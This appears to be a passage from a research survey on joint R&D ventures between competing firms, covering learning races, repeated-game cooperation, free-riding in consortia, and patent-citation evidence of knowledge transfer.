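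The contract studies contain few deals that resemble a venture between rivals. Lerner and Merges found no significant difference in control rights for "horizontal" alliances, but they defined these as alliances between two biotechnology firms or between partners of similar size, whether or not the partners sold competing products. Lerner and Malmendier's main result was, if anything, stronger when they left out contracts in which the client clearly took part in the research. Their evidence is therefore clearest for deals in which one side pays and the other does the research.

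The clauses that name particular researchers would be easier for rivals to copy than the rest of the contracts, because they require neither a client nor a clinical trial. A battery maker that follows its competitor's patents and conference papers probably knows which chemists to ask for, but the competitor may refuse to promise them, especially if that would mean taking them off its own next product.

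## The view that partners work for what they can learn

A battery maker that refuses to promise its best chemists to a joint venture may still send them if it expects them to learn something valuable. In 1989, the management scholars Gary Hamel, Yves Doz and C. K. Prahalad argued that firms working with rivals should learn as much as they can from them while giving away as little as possible. Firms that behave this way have a reason to take joint research seriously even without payments or penalties, but they may put more effort into learning than into the joint project.

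### Hamel's nine alliances

In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) studied nine international alliances in detail. He found that partners could have competitive as well as collaborative aims, that some were better at learning than others, and that unequal learning changed the partners' relative bargaining power.

Hamel distinguished between gaining access to a partner's skill and acquiring it. A firm that is good at electrodes can rely on its partner for electrolytes as long as their venture lasts, but once its own chemists can make electrolytes it no longer needs the partner. According to *Do firms create value through international strategic alliances?* (2009), Hamel found that most Western firms wanted a partner's skills to make up for their own weaknesses, while the Japanese partners wanted to acquire the skills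 themselves. A firm that wants to acquire skills has more reason to send people who can recognise and absorb what they see.

Hamel also suggested that how partners work together may affect learning more than the legal structure they choose, and that an alliance's stability may be a poor measure of its success. An alliance might end early because one firm has learned what it wanted to, or last for decades because neither has learned enough to manage alone. Hamel's nine cases can show how learning shifts power between partners, but not how often this happens.

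*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) models this shift in power. Suppose the joint electrolyte will be worth $100 million if the two battery makers finish it together, and sharing the know-how it requires costs each firm $10 million in staff time. Once they have shared the know-how, the first firm could leave and earn $90 million alone, while the second would earn nothing alone. Staying together is then worth only $10 million more than splitting up. If they divide that gain equally, the first firm gets $95 million and the second gets $5 million, which doesn't cover the second firm's $10 million cost.

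If the second firm foresees this, it will not share its know-how, and the pair loses a project that would have left them $80 million better off. The first firm's ability to leave is enough to cause this loss. In the model, both firms are willing to share only if the project's value, minus the total cost of sharing, is at least the difference between what each could earn alone afterwards. Here the project is worth $80 million after costs, which is less than the $90 million difference.

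### Private benefits, common benefits and relative scope

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explain when a partner's wish to learn threatens an alliance. They divide a firm's gains into private and common benefits. A firm earns private benefits alone, by using its partner's skills in parts of its business outside the alliance. Common benefits come from applying what both partners have learned to the alliance's own work. Competition between partners is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common benefits.

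That ratio depends on relative scope, or how much of a firm's business the alliance covers. A firm that makes only car batteries has few other uses for what it learns in a car battery alliance. A firm that also makes batteries for phones, power tools and ships can use the same knowledge in all of those markets.

Suppose each battery maker has a skill the other wants. The first firm needs 12 months to learn its partner's skill, and the second needs 24. Each spends $1 million a month on the joint laboratory, and the joint electrolyte will be ready only when both have finished learning. The first firm's new skill will be worth $40 million across its whole business, and the alliance's share of that value depends on relative scope.

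| Share of the first firm's business that the alliance covers | Private benefits | Common benefits | When the first firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $32m | $8m | Month 12 |
| 30% | $28m | $12m | Month 12 or 24 (equally good) |
| 60% | $16m | $24m | Month 24 |

After 12 months, the first firm has the skill and can collect its private benefits whether or not it stays. The benefits that motivated it to join and learn quickly therefore no longer motivate it to stay. Another 12 months would cost it $12 million, so it stays only if the joint electrolyte is worth at least that much to it. If the alliance covers 20 per cent of its business, it leaves at month 12.

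The second firm has then spent $12 million on a skill it has only half learned. It could have prevented this by sending better chemists and finishing in 18 months. The first firm would then have had to stay only six months longer to collect $8 million, and would have done so. The second firm could also have guarded its own know-how so that the first firm needed 18 months to learn it, which would again have left the first firm only six months to wait. A partner that fears being left behind therefore has a reason both to send better people and to have them share less of what they know.

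*The Scope of Alliances* argues that an alliance's scope changes the kind of benefits partners receive. In the example, widening the project to cover 60 per cent of the first firm's business would keep that firm in the alliance for the full two years. But a wider project also exposes more know-how. Firms that narrow a project to prevent leakage may give their partners less reason to finish it.

### A partner that closes up

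A firm that has finished learning may stay in the alliance but contribute less. *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) simulates the consequences. In its model, two firms start joint research in week 5 and aim to produce 30 patents, which they will share equally. If neither firm has private goals, their scientists stay open with one another and reach the target around week 30.

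Kapmeier then gave the first firm a private goal of 10 patents in an unrelated business, for which it needed knowledge from the alliance. Its scientists became less open as they approached that goal. The second firm's scientists responded by sharing less, and its managers lost trust and began to withdraw staff. But these changes happened too late to stop the alliance from reaching its target.

The alliance did worse when the first firm wanted only two private patents. The firm met this goal soon after the start and stopped being open with its partner while much of the joint work remained. The second firm withdrew its scientists around week 17, and research productivity fell. A partner with modest private aims can be more disruptive than one with ambitious aims because it achieves them sooner.

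These results depend on Kapmeier's assumptions about how people react, including that scientists respond to secrecy with secrecy and that firms tend to match each other's staffing. He supports the second assumption with an example from earlier research: an Indian firm withdrew a large part of its resources from an alliance, its American partner withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended. The first assumption seems realistic for colleagues who share a laboratory, but it is less clear that managers elsewhere would notice the change as quickly as they do in the simulation.

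### Why learning brings out effort and secrecy

Private benefits can weaken free-riding because a firm does not have to share them. In the earlier example, each of n identical firms chooses an effort of 10/n. Suppose each firm also learns something worth 3 to its own business from each unit of its effort, without harming the others. It then chooses 10/n + 3. Each firm's effort rises from 5 to 8 in a venture with two members, and from 0.25 to 3.25 in a consortium of 40.

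Efficient effort also rises, from 10 to 13, because work is now more valuable. Even so, the two-firm venture's share of the possible surplus rises from 75 to 85 per cent, and the consortium's rises from 5 to 44 per cent. Learning helps most in large groups, where each member's share of the joint results is smallest. The extra effort disappears once there is nothing left to learn.

When what one partner learns harms another, firms have less reason to send their best researchers. Suppose a battery maker could send its best electrolyte chemist to the joint laboratory instead of an ordinary one. Taking her off its own product would cost it $3 million, but she would bring back know-how worth $6 million more than what the ordinary chemist would learn. If she talks freely, she also adds $4 million to the joint results, of which her firm gets half, and reveals secrets that cost her firm $5 million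 in lost business. Her firm would then gain $8 million and lose $8 million, so it gains nothing overall by sending her.

If she listens carefully and says little, she adds nothing extra to the joint results, but the leakage costs her firm only $1 million, so the firm gains $2 million by sending her. Without the $6 million of learning, it would have kept her at home. The firm sends a better chemist because of what she can learn, but this doesn't improve the joint research, so the quality of secondees may be a misleading sign of how much a firm contributes.

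Firms do restrict contact for reasons like these. Arora and colleagues retell the case of Nypro, a plastics moulder that worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. The project required a lot of joint problem-solving, but Nypro's senior managers opposed attempts to integrate the two engineering teams more fully. Much of Nypro's technology was secret rather than patented, and the managers feared that Vistakon's engineers might take it to competing moulders. They also worried that Vistakon could use it to develop other ways of making lenses, or to bargain for lower prices. The alliance continued, although the engineers could have used more sharing.

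SEMATECH's members were similarly reluctant to share their knowledge of manufacturing processes (Grindley et al., 1994). The consortium had planned to develop a complete state-of-the-art production process at its own facility, but it moved towards spreading knowledge and transferring technology instead. Its members' technology also differed considerably in sophistication, so there was a danger that weaker firms would free-ride on the leaders.

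*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes how a firm that shares openly invites its partner to exploit it, while partners that guard what they know in order to win learn less together. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) treat learning races as a form of free-riding, since the racing firm pursues private benefits at the expense of the total benefit. Unlike an ordinary shirker, though, a racing firm may work harder than anyone else until it has learned what it wants, so a partner that watches only for idleness will miss the free-riding.

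### Evidence from alliances between competitors

If partners join to acquire each other's skills, alliances should change more when the partners have different skills to offer. In *Learning from competing partners*, Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000) tested this on alliances between competing firms in Europe, North America and Asia. They compared link alliances, where partners contribute different capabilities, with scale alliances, where they contribute similar ones. For example, an electrolyte specialist and an electrode specialist would form a link alliance, while two firms that pool similar chemists to save money would form a scale alliance.

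Dussauge and colleagues found that link alliances were more likely than scale alliances to be reorganised or taken over by one partner. Scale alliances were more likely to continue without material changes. This fits the idea that a firm that has learned its partner's skills can demand new terms or buy the partner out.

However, the two types were equally likely to shut down, and did so at similar ages. The simplest version of the theory, in which the faster learner leaves as soon as it has finished learning, does not easily explain this. The result fits the theory if the faster learner usually takes over the alliance instead of leaving it, but takeovers also have other causes. For example, a firm may buy out a partner with different skills because it has discovered how valuable the combination is, without having learned to do the partner's work. Dussauge and colleagues inferred learning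 from what happened to the alliances, so their results are better evidence of greater learning in link alliances than of a race to learn.

The results also suggest a drawback to choosing partners with complementary skills. These partners have less opportunity to free-ride when the project needs both contributions, but they also have more to learn from each other. Their venture may start with strong effort on both sides and become less stable as their skills converge.

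Patent citations offer a more direct way to measure whether partners learn from each other. *Learning to collaborate through collaboration* instead considers how 55 small biotechnology firms allied with Eli Lilly could learn an expert partner's internal routines for collaboration and use them in their own research. Lilly would probably lose little if a small partner learned to run its own teams better, so this kind of learning could give the small firm a reason to take part without giving Lilly much reason to be secretive.

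### How often firms race

In *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (Inkpen, 2000), the management scholar Andrew Inkpen found the concepts of Khanna and colleagues interesting but thought their reliance on simple economic models left them somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. He later called the idea of a race to learn "largely unrealistic", because it was unclear why a firm that expected to lose would enter one.

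The two battery makers illustrate the objection. If the second firm knows that its partner will leave after 12 months, it should join only if a half-learned skill is worth the $12 million it will have spent by then. Otherwise, it should refuse or insist on different terms. Arora and colleagues also cite studies from 1996, 1999 and 2000 as evidence that few firms seem to intend to race, even though learning is an important goal in many alliances.

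A partial answer is that, in their model, races occur when the partners are similarly good at learning. Neither firm then gains a large advantage, so each can learn as much as possible without causing the other to stop sharing. If one is so much better at learning that its partner would lose by sharing under any circumstances, the firms exchange no know-how and there is nothing to race for.

Between these extremes, the stronger firm does better by limiting its own ability to learn. In the earlier example, the first firm could earn $90 million by leaving, so its partner refused to share. Suppose the first firm restricts what the staff it sends to the venture may tell colleagues at home, so that it would earn only $60 million by leaving. The two firms now gain $40 million by staying together and split it equally. After the costs of sharing, the first firm has $70 million and the second has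 $10 million, so both are better off than if they had shared nothing.

Some companies have adopted rules that resemble this. Steve Steinhilber, while running strategic alliances at the network equipment maker Cisco, recommended that some alliances restrict a partner's information to certain employees and keep it from groups developing similar technology. Toyota separated the consultants who help its suppliers improve from the department that negotiates prices, so that suppliers could accept help without fearing that Toyota would demand a price cut. Toyota also taught its production methods to General Motors, a direct competitor, which is hard to explain if every firm is trying to win a race.

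These examples show that firms sometimes restrain themselves, but not how much more their partners share as a result. Most of Toyota's suppliers are not its rivals, and a company has good reason to advertise its restraint to future partners. To encourage sharing, the restraint must also be visible and hard to reverse. Arora and colleagues accept that Cisco would probably remove its internal barriers if an alliance broke down, so the barriers would delay its use of a partner's information rather than prevent it. In a joint laboratory, the barriers would also have to cover what researchers remember. A chemist who returns to her own firm after two years can follow every rule about documents and still know which experiments are not worth trying.

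A strong firm can also reassure its partners by choosing ones whose know-how overlaps. Learning from two such partners gives the firm little more to use against them than learning from one. Arora and colleagues show that this can make sharing possible where a single alliance would fail. But overlap discourages sharing if one partner could finish the other's part of the project, because the firm could then take the second partner's knowledge and drop that partner.

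Uncertainty about a project's value can make partners more willing to share know-how. Suppose the joint electrolyte is equally likely to be worth $200 million or nothing, rather than certain to be worth $100 million, and the first firm could still earn $90 million by leaving. If the electrolyte proves worthless, the firms separate and the second gets nothing. If it is worth $200 million, they gain $110 million by staying together, and the second firm gets $55 million of that. Its average return is $27.5 million, more than the $10 million that sharing costs it. A firm that would guard its know-how in a routine project may therefore be willing to share it in a riskier one.

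## The view that repeated dealing keeps partners working

If a firm leaves a joint venture once it has learned what it wants, it gives up any gains from later projects with the same partner. If those projects are valuable enough, the firm has a reason to stay and work hard even when no court could make it do so. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly.

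### How the future can restrain a firm

In the earlier two-firm example, each firm earns 50 if both work at 10 and 37.5 if both drop to 5. A firm that drops to 5 alone earns 62.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by shirking, whatever the other does.

Suppose the firms expect to face this choice every period with no fixed end. They agree to work hard until one of them shirks, after which both will return permanently to an effort of 5. A firm that shirks gains 12.5 once and loses 12.5 in every later period. If it gives next period's payoff half the weight of today's, the later losses count as 6.25, 3.125 and so on, which add up to 12.5, the same as the gain. Hard work is therefore an equilibrium if the weight is at least 0.5.

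The weight firms give to future profits depends on the interest rate and on how likely they are to be working together next period. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a period, a 55 per cent chance of another period together is enough to keep them working. Each firm must be able to see when the other shirks, but doesn't have to prove it.

Both firms would gain by forgiving a lapse, so the threat to stop cooperating for good may not be believable. If they instead suspend cooperation for two periods and then resume, the weight has to be about 0.62. Some forgiveness may still be sensible. *Reframing Opportunism in Strategic Alliances*, a 2017 paper based on interviews with alliance managers, argues that mild opportunism can improve performance, because a firm can gain private benefits without spoiling its chances of future cooperation.

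The prospect of future projects makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which both firms always shirk, each expecting the other to.

### What weakens the threat

The table shows how large the weight on next period's payoff must be when one feature of the example changes. It assumes that cooperation ends for good once a partner notices shirking.

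| Change to the example | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The partner notices shirking half the time | 0.67 |
| The partner notices shirking one time in five | 0.83 |
| Effort is worth twice as much this period as later | 0.80 |
| The partners see only whether the project succeeded | No weight is enough |
| Both know which period is the last | No weight is enough |

A known end date undermines cooperation from the start. In the last period, neither firm has any future cooperation to lose, so both shirk. Because they expect this, they also have nothing to lose by shirking in the period before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. This complicates the advice of Bonatti and Hörner, who found that deadlines discourage partners from waiting for each other. Partners can get the benefits of both deadlines and repeated dealing if each project has a deadline and they expect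 to do another one together.

Repeated dealing keeps partners working only if they think another venture together is fairly likely. Eureka ventures last three and a half years on average. If two firms find out who shirked only at the end of a venture that long, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, they need about a 70 per cent chance of a second venture to keep both working.

Luck is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the joint results are worth either 400 or nothing, with a 50 per cent chance of success if both firms work and 37.5 per cent if one shirks. Average payoffs are the same as before, but neither firm can now tell whether the other worked. If they stop cooperating after a failure, even two firms that always work will cooperate for only two periods on average. Firms that cared as much about the future as the present would therefore have only 25 to lose. Shirking gains a firm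 12.5 and raises its chance of losing the 25 by 12.5 percentage points, an expected loss of about 3.

The number of members makes no difference in this example if everyone notices shirking and responds to it. In a consortium of 40, a shirker gains 47.5 once and loses 47.5 in every later period, so the necessary weight is still 0.5. That loss requires all 39 other members to stop working hard. If only one does, the shirker loses about 2.4 a period while still gaining 47.5. Large consortia therefore need some way to agree on who has shirked and how to respond.

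When a big prize doubles the value of effort for one period, the gain from shirking in that period rises from 12.5 to 50, while the later losses stay the same. The prize may also end the partnership. A battery maker that expects the joint research to produce an electrolyte good enough to dominate the market may not need its partner afterwards, so the threat of losing future projects would no longer deter it from shirking.

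Some critics think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong starting point. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unilateral Commitments and the Importance of Process in Alliances* argues that the model underrates what a partner can achieve by committing itself first. Whether committing first works depends on the project. In the example above, a firm whose partner has irrevocably committed to an effort of 10 still does best by choosing 5. But if one firm develops the electrolyte and the other an electrode that is useless without it, each may do best by matching its partner's effort, so a commitment to high effort by one can lead the other to work equally hard.

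### Informal agreements

In economics, a relational contract is an agreement that no court could enforce, so it rests on the parties' concern for their future dealings. For *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) interviewed people who design and negotiate alliances. These practitioners put more weight on relationships, and on how a joint project affects each parent company's other business, than on the hold-up problems that transaction cost economists emphasise.

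In this model, an informal agreement survives if the largest temptation to break it is smaller than the present value of what the pair gains by keeping it. Suppose two battery makers have one plant each, and the plants earn $2 million each if the firms run them together. This year, running them together would also earn the first firm's main business $10 million and cost the second's $6 million. The pair would gain $8 million, but the second firm would lose $4 million, so it is tempted to refuse if each firm controls its own plant.

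Suppose keeping the agreement gives the pair $1.5 million a year more than the best they could do without trust. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, this extra income is worth $15 million today, which easily outweighs a $4 million temptation to break the agreement.

If a joint company owns both plants and either parent can insist on running them, the temptation to break the agreement comes in different years than it does for separate owners. Running the plants might help one parent by $10 million and hurt the other by $20 million. The first parent would gain about $11 million by insisting, after $1 million spent haggling over the profits, although the pair would be worse off. At 10 per cent interest, future cooperation is still worth enough to stop that parent from insisting. At 20 per cent, it is worth only $7.5 million, which would sustain an agreement between separate owners but not this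 one. Baker and colleagues argue more generally in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that ownership changes the temptation to break a promise, so firms can choose a form of ownership that makes their promises easier to keep.

The model also implies that a better formal contract can weaken an informal agreement, because the firms have less to lose if trust breaks down. Suppose a contract in the effort game raises each firm's earnings after a breakdown from 37.5 to 45 a period. Unless the contract also makes shirking less tempting, the weight firms must place on future earnings for cooperation to last rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

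Baker and colleagues studied nearly 12,500 deals in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology between 1973 and 2001. About nine in ten pairs of firms did only one deal together, and just 57 pairs did five or more. But partners can have many chances to respond to each other within a single alliance, so the rarity of repeat deals is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The 372 alliances that firms formally ended had lasted a median of 33 months.

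A firm may also behave well because other potential partners are watching. The 24 most active firms made up less than 1 per cent of the companies in the data but took part in 32 per cent of the alliances, and each had dealt with an average of 15 of the other 23. Baker and colleagues suggest that news travels quickly among such firms, which should make informal agreements easier to sustain, but they did not test this. News of a broken promise to fund a trial is fairly easy to pass on, but if a firm complains that its partner sent second-rate chemists, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the complaint is true.

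Partners also need a shared idea of what they have promised. The title of Gibbons's *Deals That Start When You Sign Them* comes from Oliver Williamson's description of relational contracts in a 2002 conversation. The description fits joint research because partners often cannot say what a fair contribution is until the work has begun. This may be one reason firms cannot simply copy a successful partnership. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, ask why valuable practices spread slowly even among competitors that understand them and have strong reasons to adopt them.

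### Parkhe's test

Parkhe (1993), in *Strategic Alliance Structuring*, tested some of these ideas on data from 111 alliances. Game theory suggests that alliances will perform worse and end sooner when partners have more opportunity to cheat and are less certain of each other's behaviour. Parkhe combined this with transaction cost economics, and the data generally supported the resulting model.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the prospect of future cooperation makes firms work harder. Partners in a successful alliance have good reason to expect a long future together, so the success could cause the expectation. Managers of a failing alliance may also be quick to see opportunism in their partner. Parkhe's companion paper, *Partner Nationality and the Structure-Performance Relationship in Strategic Alliances*, adds that different features of an alliance may matter for partners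 of different nationalities.

### Free-riding in a machine-tool consortium

Fonti and colleagues measured free-riding more directly, in a consortium that did early research on the design, manufacture and use of machine tools. Its 40 members were American universities, firms and government agencies, which shared the results and could leave at any time. After seven exploratory interviews, the researchers held phone interviews of about an hour with the people who managed each organisation's part in the consortium. The final sample contained 21 firms, nine universities and eight agencies.

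The study asked each member to rate the other members it knew, rather than report its own effort. Members rated both potential and actual performance on a scale from 1 to 7, and the gap between the two ratings was the measure of free-riding. Each organisation received ratings from about 8.5 others on average, and the average gap was 1.1 points.

Members also rated the whole consortium's potential and actual performance, and the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two ratings as greater effectiveness. To measure members' views of how collaborative their peers were, the researchers asked them to draw lines between the universities, firms and agencies that worked together and to rate the strength of each link from 1 to 7. A firm's peers were the other firms, and a university's peers were the other universities.

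Free-riding was highest among members that thought the consortium either very effective or barely effective. In the regression that included both perceptions, the coefficient on effectiveness was 0.205 and the coefficient on its square was 0.183. These figures imply that free-riding was lowest among members that thought the consortium slightly less effective than average. Other things being equal, free-riding was about 0.46 points higher than this minimum among members that rated the consortium most effective, and 0.36 points higher among those that rated it least effective.

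Members free-rode less if they thought their peers collaborated more. The coefficient was −0.125, so a three-point increase in perceived collaboration went with a decrease of about 0.4 points in free-riding. Members that received in-kind contributions, such as equipment or the use of facilities, also free-rode less, by about a third of a point. Fonti and colleagues suggest that these members may have felt pressure to give something back.

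The result for peers fits the idea that firms work as long as others do, but the result for effectiveness fits less well. Members with the highest opinion of the consortium did less, whereas in a repeated game they should work harder because they have more to lose if the venture breaks down. Their doing less makes sense in a group of 40 if each member thinks the consortium will succeed without its own effort.

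The effects are modest. Adding the two perceptions to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 36.7 to 39.5 per cent. Fonti and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass, but the main coefficients in the full regression would also pass two-tailed tests.

The measure of free-riding raises more serious doubts, because a member that tries hard but lacks skill, or whose experiment fails, can also fall short of what others think it could do. The measure of peer collaboration is imprecise too, because it averages a group's links with the other two groups as well as the links within it. Universities also scored much higher on it, with a correlation of 0.75, so with 38 organisations the researchers had little chance of separating the effect of collaborative peers from that of being a university.

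The survey was also taken only once, so it cannot show whether members' opinions changed their effort. Fonti and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each member's opinions from those of the members it talked to most. The results were similar, but the researchers do not claim strong evidence of cause and effect. The study also provides little evidence about rivals, because the consortium worked on basic technology and, they say, rivalry was not an issue.

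Some of their advice to managers goes well beyond the evidence. They suggest keeping members from thinking the consortium is too effective, if necessary by spreading rumours that play down its success. IESE Insight describes this more gently as dampening rosy outlooks. This might get a little more effort from complacent members, but any that discovered the trick would have less reason to believe what else the manager said.

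### Experiments on effort

To test whether opinions affect effort, Fonti and colleagues recruited 879 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read about an imaginary alliance and said how much they would invest in it. For 677 participants, the researchers randomly varied how well the alliance was doing, and for the other 202, how much its members collaborated.

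Both patterns appeared again. The effect of collaborative peers was about the same size as in the consortium, with a standardised coefficient of −0.18 compared with −0.21. But free-riding rose less sharply when the alliance was doing very well. Fonti and colleagues think people may judge even a small reduction in effort harshly when a venture is succeeding. If so, the partners' ratings exaggerated how much the most satisfied members of the consortium were holding back.

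Random assignment makes it much clearer that opinions can affect what people say they would invest. But these hypothetical investments are very different from a firm's decisions about its best researchers. Only 42 per cent of the participants had any budgeting experience, and none had to take a chemist off their own product or worry about helping a competitor. The experiments support Fonti and colleagues' explanation for the pattern in the consortium, but they cannot show how strong the effect is among real firms.

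Laboratory studies of individuals have found similar results. According to Fonti and colleagues, Kerr in 1983 and Schnake in 1991 found in experiments that people free-ride when they think their group is doing extremely well or extremely badly. Schnake called people's reluctance to work for shirkers the "sucker effect".

Agarwal and colleagues studied incentives and communication in laboratory experiments on alliances. Fonti and colleagues cite this work to support the view that communication can move partners towards cooperation by building trust and a shared identity. Communication also helped in the laboratory test of Aghion and Tirole's model. In the machine-tool consortium, however, members that spent more time communicating with each other did not free-ride significantly less.

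## Does knowledge pass between partners? The evidence of patent citations

Firms that hope to learn from a partner, or fear leaking secrets to it, assume that know-how passes between partners. Researchers cannot observe this across hundreds of alliances, so many look for evidence in patents. An American patent lists the earlier patents on which it builds. If one firm cites another's patents more often after the two form an alliance, researchers infer that it has learned from its partner.

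Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, turned this idea into a measure, the cross-citation rate. For firm A and its partner B:

cross-citation rate of A to B = (citations to B's patents in A's patents) ÷ (all citations in A's patents)

Suppose firm A specialises in electrolytes and firm B in electrodes.

| | Before the alliance | After the alliance |
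|---|---|---|
| A's citations to B's patents | 5 of 500 (1%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| B's citations to A's patents | 4 of 400 (1%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Sum of the two rates | 2% | 4% |

A seems to have learned from B, while B seems to have learned nothing from A. The sum of the two rates shows how much the firms' technologies overlap. Dividing by all of A's citations corrects for A now citing everyone more, but not for growth in B's patenting. If B had doubled its patents, A would have had more of them to cite, and its rate could have risen even without an alliance. Researchers therefore need to compare allies with similar firms that did not work together.

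### Partners that grew closer and partners that grew apart

Mowery and colleagues studied 792 two-firm alliances that began in 1985 or 1986, each with at least one American partner. They compared each pair's patents from 1979 to 1984 with those from 1987 to 1994. They also formed a control group of 858 pairs by pairing firms from the same sample at random and dropping pairs that had an alliance with each other.

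On average, alliances made almost no difference. The allies' summed rate rose by 0.22 percentage points from 0.57 per cent. After adjusting for nationality and industry, the rise was only about 0.06 points larger than among the random pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That average combines rises and falls. The summed rate rose in only 191 of the alliances, by 2.1 points on average. It fell in others, and the falls totaled more than half as much as the rises. Regardless of direction, allies' rates changed by 0.62 points more than those of random pairs, far more than chance would explain. Patents in the sample made about ten citations each, so if one partner accounted for the whole 0.62 points, it would have made roughly one more or one fewer citation to the other for every 16 of its patents.

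Mowery and colleagues conclude that some firms acquire their partners' skills while others use an alliance to specialise. If one firm designs a chip and the other manufactures it, each needs to know only enough about the other's work to coordinate. On this reading, partners work in order to learn in only a minority of alliances, and firms often exaggerate the risk of being copied.

However, the evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. Two firms that have never cited each other cannot grow apart on this measure. This is probably more common among random pairs than among allies, because firms tend to choose partners whose patents they already cite. Allies could therefore show larger changes than random pairs even if alliances had no effect.

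Some of the changes are also implausibly large. One pair's rate fell by 50 percentage points, which is almost a quarter of all the falls put together, and another's rose by 40. Some firms in the sample made more than 10,000 citations and others made hardly any. A firm that had made two citations before its alliance, one of them to its partner, would show a fall of 50 percentage points if it never cited that partner again.

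### Joint companies, contracts and competitors

Among the 191 pairs that grew closer, those with an equity joint venture did so by an estimated 1.4 points more than those with a contract, a large difference compared with the average rise of 2.1. One-way contracts such as licences did less to bring partners closer than two-way contracts such as joint development.

These results suggest that joint ownership helps knowledge pass between partners, but they do not show why. Owning a company together may make partners less afraid to share what they know, or it may put their engineers in the same building. The results are also compatible with Sampson's evidence that equity often reduces patenting, since partners can learn a lot from each other and still invent less.

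The advantage of equity also appeared when Mowery and colleagues looked at how much each firm learned, but it was no longer significant once they controlled for firms' size and research spending. They had those figures for only 155 of the 382 firms in this part of the analysis, so the smaller sample may partly explain the loss of significance.

The most relevant result for ventures between rivals is that partners in the same line of business grew closer by about 1.1 points less than other partners did, as one would expect if competitors guard their know-how. But only about 8 per cent of the 191 pairs were in the same business, so the estimate depends on about 15 alliances.

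*Do alliances promote knowledge flows?* (Hagedoorn, Gomes-Casseres and Jaffe, 2006) seems to point the other way. It found that knowledge flows between allies, as measured by citations, were greater when the partners had similar businesses, similar technology or nearby locations. Both findings can be true. Firms in the same business may cite each other a lot with or without an alliance, while an alliance may add less to what they already know of each other's work.

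Hagedoorn and colleagues also found that more knowledge flowed between allies than between firms with no alliance, but less than between units of the same firm. This gives more support to the expectation that partners learn from each other, but it also suggests that allies do not share knowledge as fully as a single firm does internally.

Some of the evidence bears on the idea of a race to learn. Mowery and colleagues found no support for Hamel, Doz and Prahalad's claim that Japanese firms learned more from alliances than other firms did. If anything, Japanese firms learned slightly less from their American partners than other foreign firms did. Firms learned more from partners whose patents they had already been citing, which fits the idea that a firm has to know a field before it can absorb much from someone else. Firms that spent more on research relative to sales did not learn more.

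### Does a joint company stop leaks?

A joint company might increase learning by making everything easier to copy, including technology the partners never meant to share. *Alliance Structure and the Scope of Knowledge Transfer* (Oxley and Wada, 2009) tests this on agreements between American and Japanese firms, using filings with the Japanese government. It compares equity joint ventures with bare licences, in which the firms share no ownership.

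Joint ventures transferred more of the technology the agreement covered than licences did, and the Japanese firms built it into their own inventions sooner. But significantly less unrelated technology leaked. If the battery makers' deal covered electrolytes, for example, one would expect a joint company to lead to more citations to electrolyte patents and fewer to electrode patents than a licence would.

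This is some of the best evidence that joint ownership guards against opportunism. Oxley and Wada credit the joint company's administrative controls. If joint companies worked only by bringing people together, we would expect them to leak more knowledge of every kind. However, the comparison is with licences, so it does not show whether a joint company leaks less than joint research under a contract.

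Shimbo (2007), in *The Choice of Forms in Licensing Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion by asking why firms chose joint ventures. He studied Japanese petrochemical companies that bought foreign technology between the late 1960s and early 1980s. They were more likely to form a joint venture with the seller when their own technology resembled the seller's. Such buyers needed less help to absorb the technology but were better able to use it in ways the contract did not allow. For example, the American company Goodrich chose a joint venture when it supplied Nippon Zeon with PVC technology because it wanted to control its expertise. When Zeon later set up a related firm, Goodrich worried that its know-how would leak.

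This shows what Goodrich feared but does not show whether the joint venture prevented it. Shimbo does not rule out that joint ventures also transferred more knowledge once they were running.

### How learning changes over time

In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) report that citations between allies rise for a while and then fall. *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) compared alliances of different lengths and found a similar pattern, with the most learning in those of intermediate length.

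Both results fit the view that partners contribute in order to learn, but they do not show that a firm stops contributing once it has learned what it can. Citations would also fall if the partner had become more secretive or if the technology they shared had gone out of date.

Partners may also need less protection as working together becomes normal in their industry. Frankort (2013), in *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, followed pairs of allied firms in American information technology from 1980 to 1999, with 1,888 yearly observations. As the number of new alliances in the industry grew from a few dozen a year to several hundred, partners working under contracts came to transfer as much knowledge as partners in joint ventures.

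Frankort suggests that firms had come to expect cooperation from one another, and that a firm that broke this norm risked its reputation. This supports the view that concern for future dealings keeps partners honest and can partly replace ownership. But the improvement was mainly in alliances between two firms, so it is less reassuring for a large consortium. It also appeared more in software and microelectronics than in computers and telecommunications equipment.

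Other things also changed over those two decades. For example, a 1984 law reduced the antitrust risks of joint research in the United States. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a norm of cooperation.

### Who adds the citations

All of this depends on what a citation means, and a citation often does not mean that the inventor knew about the earlier patent. *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (2006) reports that examiners add two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40 per cent of patents. At the average rate, examiners would have added 16 of firm A's 24 citations to firm B. The paper warns that studies which do not separate examiners' citations from the rest may be biased or may overstate the significance of their results.

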